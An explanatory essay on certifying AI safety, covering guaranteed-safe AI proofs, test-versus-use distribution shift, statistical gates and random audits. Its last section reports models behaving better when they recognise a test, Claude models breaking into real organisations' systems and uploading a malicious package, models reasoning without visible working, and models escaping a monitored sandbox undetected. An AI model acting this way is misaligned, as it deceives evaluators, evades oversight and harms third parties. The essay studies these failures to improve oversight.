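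Both guarantees also assume that people's preferences don't change and that people can evaluate an entire state of society. Measuring a world model's accuracy exactly would require already knowing the true probabilities. Berdoz and Wattenhofer suggest using a conservative estimate, which the overseer would have to check separately.

### The case for guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues propose a broader family of methods with the same dependence on a world model. A "guaranteed safe" system has three parts.

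- A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world.
- A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or proves a limit on the probability that it doesn't.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone can't justify high confidence in a powerful system. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for several months before releasing it, and users got around its safeguards within a day. A developer could also plant a hidden trigger that is cryptographically hard to find by testing. Statistical limits from testing hold only if future inputs resemble the test inputs. Dalrymple and colleagues compare AI to bridges. In the 1870s, about a quarter of bridges collapsed within a decade, and better engineering theory later cut the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade. In the talk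 *Provably Safe AI*, co-author Max Tegmark proposes making artificial general intelligence illegal unless it comes with quantitative safety bounds, as the law already requires for drugs.

For an overseer, a proof has a major advantage over a test result, because it doesn't matter who produced it. A program that checks proofs can be only a few hundred lines long, and the overseer can run its own copy. Steve Omohundro, another co-author, made this point in the comments on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. An untrusted AI could submit a design with a proof, and a trusted system could check the proof with little computation before anyone used the design.

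However, the authority still has to judge the world model and the specification. The company might prove that its agent never sends a van over a bridge whose listed weight limit is too low, but if the map lists the wrong limit, the proof is still valid and the van may still fall through. Small modelling errors also add up. Dalrymple and colleagues note that if the model has at most a probability p of being wrong at each step, a proof covering n steps gives a real-world probability of safety of at least (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 0.1% and 1,000 steps, that lower bound is only about 37%.

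### The objection and the replies

Andrew Dickson's essay, *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), makes this its main objection. He argues that physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of formal rules, and that nobody could collect accurate enough data about the starting conditions to prove strong guarantees about the real world. Engineers verified software for a Mars lander, for example, but that didn't prove the landing would succeed. Dickson accepts that AI will help with proving theorems, but he expects the hardest problems to arise earlier, in the modelling and specification, so rapid progress in AI theorem proving doesn't address his objection.

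Omohundro replied that engineers don't need to verify arbitrary systems, because they can design new ones to be verifiable. A commenter answered that this protects a program from outside harm but doesn't stop the program from harming other things. One can prove that software never runs two motors in opposite directions. It is much harder to prove that its ordinary requests will never trigger an unknown bug in someone else's database, since the proof would have to describe every system the software might affect.

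The fullest reply is *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* by Nora Ammann, a co-author of the framework. She argues that a world model can be accurate without being exact. For example, it might include only an upper limit of 50 degrees on a temperature, which can be correct even if nobody can predict the temperature itself. The delivery company could likewise assume that every bridge can carry only half its listed weight. The proof would then hold despite moderate errors in the map, but it would rule out some good routes. Ammann also recommends monitoring the system in use and switching to a simpler, trusted controller whenever the data don't match the model.

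This seems a good answer where people know roughly how wrong a model could be, as with bridges, but it is much less convincing for human behavior. Ammann thinks the approach is unsuited to chatbots and better suited to managing power grids or supply chains. But she also presents it as a way to use AI systems that might be able to manipulate people. In a comment on her post, a critic asked how anyone could build a cautious but correct model of human psychology, or specify that an AI won't exploit it.

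Part of her answer is to restrict what the AI can communicate. If many plans satisfy the specification, an AI could hide a message or a harmful side effect in its choice among them. Ammann would require a proof that only one solution exists, so that the AI can only give that solution or decline to answer. But most routing problems have many acceptable plans, and the critic asked what fraction of economically valuable work could meet this requirement. Ammann would also accept a looser limit on how much information the choice can carry.

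The research has since moved toward narrower uses. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) had planned to fund a general-purpose workflow for guaranteed safe AI, but its page for the *Safeguarded AI* programme now lists that part as cancelled. ARIA redirected the effort toward modelling and verification tools, which it expects to apply first in cybersecurity and microelectronics. In a November 2025 update, it explained that AI may change society sooner than expected and that results come faster in information technology.

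Critics of the original plan object less to this version. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds dismissed one biological proposal as needing about a thousand years of progress in microbiology, but he broadly supports using AI to write verified software, though not as a substitute for work on the safety of AI itself. A proof that the transport authority's servers have no exploitable bugs would protect them from an AI that tries to break in, but it wouldn't help the authority decide whether to approve the routing agent.

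## When use differs from the test

The transport authority approves the routing agent after 299 clean trials on days like last summer's. In December the roads are icy, and many of the parcels are gifts that have to arrive by a fixed date. The certificate's bound on the failure rate is still valid for summer days, but the trials contain no evidence about December.

### The step that fails

Call the distribution of test days P. The argument behind the certificate has three steps.

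1. The company draws the test days independently from P.
2. If the agent failed on more than 1% of days from P, it would complete 299 trials without a failure less than 5% of the time.
3. The days on which the agent works also come from P.

The company can ensure step 1, and step 2 is arithmetic, but step 3 is an assumption about the future. If the working days come from a different distribution, Q, the certificate still holds for P but implies nothing about Q. Another three million trials from P would only measure the summer failure rate more precisely.

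A limit on the damage has to come from knowing how far Q is from P. One general measure is the total variation distance:

TV(P, Q) = the largest value of |P(A) − Q(A)| over all events A

An event is anything that can happen in a trial, including both the conditions and the result. A distance of 0.1 means that replacing a tenth of the cases would turn P into Q. Failure is one such event, so its probability can't change by more than the distance:

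failure rate in use ≤ certified failure rate + TV(P, Q)

At a distance of 0.1, a certified failure rate of 1% can become 11%. This happens if a tenth of the cases, all successes, are replaced by cases that all fail, so the distance alone can't give a better limit.

If scores lie between 0 and 1, the mean score also changes by at most the distance. The difference between two plans' mean scores can change by up to twice the distance, just as a proxy's error can count twice when plans are compared. At a distance of 0.1, a plan certified to be within 0.1 of the best may therefore be up to 0.3 below it.

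Differences between test and use weaken certificates for rare failures the most. If the company has run the millions of failure-free trials needed to certify a failure rate of one in a million, a distance of only 0.001 between test and use raises the limit to about one in 1,000.

A limit on ratios protects rare-failure certificates much better. If no kind of case is more than twice as likely in use as in the test, the failure rate can at most double. The same argument limits a quantilizer's hidden cost. The limit on ratios fails if the agent meets something the test could never have produced, such as snow when the simulator has none.

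The company will rarely know either number. No two days are exactly alike, so it can only compare broad features, such as traffic and weather. A distance computed from a few features can be smaller than the true distance but never larger. So even if December's traffic looks like July's, the two distributions may not be close.

### What changed, and what can repair it

The general bound is so loose because it allows for any kind of change. The company can get a tighter bound if it knows what changed. In the table, a label is the true outcome of a case, established by someone who checked it.

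| What changes | Example | Can old trials be reweighted? | Are fresh labels needed? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The inputs | Heavy traffic becomes more common, but plans do as well in heavy traffic as before | Yes, if the test included every kind of day and the new proportions are known | Only for kinds of day missing from the test |
| The relation between inputs and outcomes | A new law shortens drivers' legal hours, so the same plans on the same days now break it | No | Yes |
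| The agent's own actions change the conditions | The agent sends 200 vans down quiet streets, which are then no longer quiet | Rarely, because the new conditions exist only once the agent is working | Usually |

Suppose the agent fails on 0.5% of days with light traffic and 3% of days with heavy traffic. If 80% of test days had light traffic, the overall failure rate in the test was 1%. If light and heavy days become equally common in use, the rate rises to 1.75%. The total variation distance between the two traffic mixes is 0.3, so the general bound would have allowed a failure rate of up to 31%.

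Reweighting estimates the new rate without new trials. Heavy days were 20% of the test but are 50% of actual use, so each heavy trial gets a weight of 2.5 and each light trial a weight of 0.625. The uneven weights make the estimate noisier, so 1,000 trials become about as informative as 640 equally weighted ones. If the law on drivers' hours changes instead, the mix of days stays the same, so every weight is 1 and reweighting doesn't change the estimate.

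The company could also certify light and heavy days separately. An agent that fails at most 1% of the time on each kind of day fails at most 1% of the time on any mixture of them, so the company doesn't need to know the new proportions. The difficulty is getting enough trials of each kind. In *Available Guardrails*, Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026) calculate how many are needed for "gates", which let a system act only when a score suggests that its answer is reliable, and otherwise make it abstain. They aim to certify that at least 90% of the answers that pass the gate are correct.

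If 5% of those answers are actually wrong, one group needs 179 labelled examples for an 80% chance of being certified at 95% confidence. Certifying fifty groups at once requires 450 examples per group, or 22,500 in total. If 9% are wrong, which is still within the limit, each of the fifty groups needs 13,407 examples.

A system can therefore be good enough and still not be certifiable. In one test, an open-weight language model chose which software function to call. At the 90% standard, the gate could certify and pass only 17% of requests. When Priye and colleagues required separate certificates for four categories of function, the share fell to 9%.

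### One gate that failed and one that held

Priye and colleagues also changed the conditions after certification. They used CLINC150, a set of user requests that a program has to sort by what the user wants. Some requests are out of scope, meaning they fit none of the program's categories. The researchers raised the share of these requests from 6.25% in the original pool to as much as 30%. In a separate experiment, they kept the mix of requests the same but turned a share of the confident correct answers into errors.

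In the table, precision is the share of passed answers that were correct, and coverage is the share of requests that the gate passed. The target precision was 0.90.

| Change after certification | Response | Precision | Coverage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30% of requests out of scope | None | 0.753 | – |
| 30% of requests out of scope | Reweighting with the true proportions | 0.935 | 0.455 |
| 30% of requests out of scope | Reweighting with estimated proportions | 0.867 | 0.687 |
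| Confident answers become wrong, 5% severity | Recalibration on fresh labels | 0.913 | 0.517 |
| Confident answers become wrong, 10% severity | Recalibration on fresh labels | No certificate | 0 |

Reweighting met the target only when the researchers supplied the true proportions, which a real operator would have to estimate. Even then, the gate passed fewer than half of the requests. When the relation between requests and outcomes changed, reweighting could not correct for it, and new labels restored the target only for the smaller change.

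A monitor that labelled 5% of the traffic detected a small change in outcomes, of 2.5% severity, only 11.3% of the time within 2,000 probes. Small changes are hard to detect with few labels. For example, if a failure rate rises from 5% to 7.5%, a single check of 100 labelled cases with a 5% false-alarm limit catches the rise about 22% of the time. An 80% chance of catching it takes about 540 labels. A company that labels one plan in twenty would send out nearly 11,000 plans before collecting that many.

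*PAC Reasoning* (2025) reports a much better result under a different shift. Its method saves computation by letting a fast model answer the easier questions and sending the rest to a slower "thinking" model, using an uncertainty score to choose which to send. Calibration starts with the strictest cutoff for this score and loosens it step by step, testing each cutoff on labelled problems, until it can no longer certify that the loss is within the tolerance. The loss is the share of all problems that the thinking model would get right but the combined system gets wrong.

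The researchers calibrated the system on 300 problems from MATH-500, with a tolerance of 3% and a target confidence of 95%. They then tested it on sets of 200 problems in which 20, 40 or 60 came from AIME, a harder mathematics competition. The average loss stayed between 1.9% and 2.9%.

The loss stayed low because the harder problems produced higher uncertainty scores, so the system sent more of them to the thinking model. With a score based on the fast model's word probabilities, the share sent to the thinking model rose from 27% with 20 AIME problems to 37% with 60, and the reduction in token use fell from 19% to 0.5%. In a separate test with only AIME problems and a 2% tolerance, the system sent 98% of them to the thinking model. It used a third more tokens than the thinking model alone because it also generated the fast model's answers.

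In the *Available Guardrails* experiments, the score gave much less protection. Enough out-of-scope requests still passed the gate to lower precision to 0.753. When confident answers became wrong, the requests looked exactly as before, so the score couldn't rise.

The two papers also count errors differently. *PAC Reasoning* averages its loss over all problems, and any problem sent to the thinking model adds nothing to the loss, even if the thinking model gets it wrong. Precision covers only the answers that pass the gate. With a score based on the fast model's own stated confidence, the loss rose from 2.1% with 20 AIME problems to 2.9% with 60. Dividing by only the problems that the fast model answered, which is closer to measuring precision, gives a rise from about 3.0% to 4.8%, so by that measure the fast model's answers became less reliable.

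The figures for mixed problem sets are averages over 100 repetitions, but a 95% guarantee concerns how often a calibrated system exceeds the tolerance. If the average is 2.9% and the tolerance is 3%, many test sets probably exceeded the tolerance. *PAC Reasoning* excludes such shifts in the problems from its guarantee, so the result is only evidence that this system's performance declines gradually on harder mathematics. It wouldn't justify the same confidence about questions that are hard but look easy.

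### Auditing the cases in actual use

The surest way to avoid a gap between test and use is to draw the test cases from actual use. *Audited Selective Verification for Risk-Controlled N-1 Thermal Contingency Screening under Deployment Shift* (Manoharan, 2026) develops this idea for power grids. Grid operators want the network to survive the loss of any single line without overloading another. They can check each possible loss with a full simulation, but simulating all of them after every decision takes too long. Operators therefore use a quick linear estimate to decide which simulations they can safely skip.

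The estimate can become unreliable when a new automatic controller runs the grid differently from the human operators before it, because the controller's own actions change how often each situation arises. Reweighting would require knowing how much more common each situation has become, which Manoharan points out is unknown. The method instead collects new evidence for every decision.

1. Score every possible line loss with the quick estimate.
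2. Choose a random sample of the losses, without regard to their scores, and run the full simulation on each.
3. Use the sample to find the highest cutoff at which the procedure can certify that few losses below it would cause an overload.
4. Simulate every loss above the cutoff, and skip the unsampled ones below it.

The table shows the results on PEGASE, a test network with 1,354 connection points, after a change of controller. The aim was to keep overloads to at most 15% of the skipped losses, with 90% confidence.

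| Way of choosing what to skip | Skipped losses that would cause an overload | Share of full simulations run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Quick estimate alone | 33.5% | 1% |
| Quick estimate with a 10% safety margin | 33.6% | 1% |
| Cutoff calibrated on past data | 67.1% | 0% |
| Cutoff calibrated on a fresh audit | 1.1% | 47% |

Calibrating on past data did worse than using no calibration, and continually updating the cutoff from new outcomes also wasn't enough. In the most stressed conditions, the estimate predicted no overload for 97% of a group of losses that all caused overloads, so no cutoff could separate the dangerous losses from the safe ones.

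The audited guarantee treats the current list of line losses as fixed, so the only randomness is in which losses the audit selects. The guarantee therefore doesn't require the estimate to be accurate or the future to resemble the past. If the estimate is poor, the procedure can't certify a high cutoff and has to run more simulations. In another experiment, a controller that minimized cost raised the overload rate from 30% to 61%. The audited method then had to run 84% of the simulations, but kept overloads among the skipped losses to 4.3%.

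Manoharan also tested the confidence level by repeating the procedure on thousands of lists. On the worst of three networks, 5.8% of lists exceeded the 15% limit, below the permitted 10%. The formal limit applies to all losses below the cutoff, including the sampled ones. If the audit has simulated a fifth of these losses, the limit for the rest is 15% / 0.8, or about 19%.

The delivery company could do the same each evening. After the agent has finalized the next day's 10,000 plans, dispatchers would check 299 at random before any van leaves. If all 299 meet the safety rules, the authority has 95% confidence that at most 1% of that day's plans break them, however unusual the day is. For 95% confidence that every daily certificate in a year is correct, the dispatchers would need to check 886 plans each evening.

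An audit works only if people can establish the true outcome before the plans go into use. Dispatchers can add up drivers' hours in advance, but they can't observe whether a customer will be angry. If they learn the outcomes a week later, the audit certifies last week's plans, and applying the result to next week's requires assuming, as with any other test, that the new plans resemble the ones tested. An audit also leaves some failures in place. To be 95% sure that 10,000 plans contain no failures, the dispatchers would have to check 9,500 of them.

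### Systems that recognize tests

A routing plan performs the same whether or not anyone is grading it, but an AI agent may behave differently if it can tell it is being tested. "Being in a test" is then one of the inputs, with the same value in every trial. If the agent always recognizes tests, reweighting can't help, because the company has no trials in which the agent believed its actions were real.

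An overseer needs an agent to behave the same way whether or not it believes it is being tested. If it does, its ability to recognize a test does not weaken the certificate. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) calls this consistency "evaluation invariance" and distinguishes it from "evaluation awareness", the ability to recognize a test.

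Some early evidence suggests that invariance is failing. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two Anthropic models a task that tempted them to cheat. In some runs, the instructions began with a line identifying the task as part of a benchmark of agent behavior. Adding that line reduced the share of runs in which Claude Fable 5.2 took a shortcut from 34% to 7%. For its predecessor, Fable 5.1, the share fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the findings very tentative, and the comparison covers a single task. But if the pattern held generally, a test labeled as a benchmark would understate the newer model's cheating by a factor of almost five.

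Anthropic has measured test awareness on a larger scale. According to cheema, the company reviewed transcripts of its automated behavior tests using tools that read a model's internal state. In 43% of the transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, the evidence linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. cheema complains that Anthropic said little about whether, or by how much, this made the model look safer than it is.

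If awareness changed an agent's behavior in 43% of its trials, and the trials certified a failure rate of 1%, the total variation bound allows a failure rate of up to 44% in use. The true rate may be far lower, since awareness can change a choice without turning a failure into a success. But the certificate can't rule out 44% unless the effect is measured.

The opposite mistake has already caused harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems during security tests. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Stan's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (2026) reports that in one case Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public software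 library.

The search for these incidents also shows how an audit can miss cases. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. It had overlooked a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access, which included the fourth incident. A wider scan of about 481 million transcripts found no others of similar or greater severity. A random audit has the same weakness, because its guarantee covers only the cases on the list it samples from.

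Stan's explanation, that the models believed a false description of their surroundings, seems too generous. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames poor operational security, but also motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. It gives the same causes for an incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organization that had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access for a security test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the test's scope that affected real people and organizations.

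Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the AISI test in simulation. The model often concluded that its targets were simulated people and gave invalid reasons. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other developers. They advise treating bad behavior in a test as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as a simulation. An evaluator who discounts such failures would count them as clean trials, making the certificate too optimistic.

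XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models have behaved better in this kind of test, but that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the reason is better training or greater awareness of being tested. An improvement from better training would probably carry over to actual use, but one that depends on recognizing tests would not.

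Audits of actual use avoid part of this problem. If the company picks which plans to check after the agent has finalized all of them, the agent can't treat the checked plans differently from the others. But the audit covers only work the agent has already done, and no finite test can rule out behavior that begins after the test ends.

An overseer therefore also has to monitor the agent while it works, often by having a second AI model review its actions and written reasoning. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than AISI anticipated.

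A Chinese news account of the findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing down any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes. Monitoring a model's written reasoning can reveal little if the model doesn't need to write any. AISI also found that models sometimes change their behavior depending on whether they are monitored.

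In another experiment, AISI asked models to break out of a simulated restricted environment while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the most weakly protected version of the environment, 45% of the attempts that Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The Mythos 5.2 model tested was a pre-release version without its usual safeguards, and it refused to try in 64% of runs. The monitor still caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.
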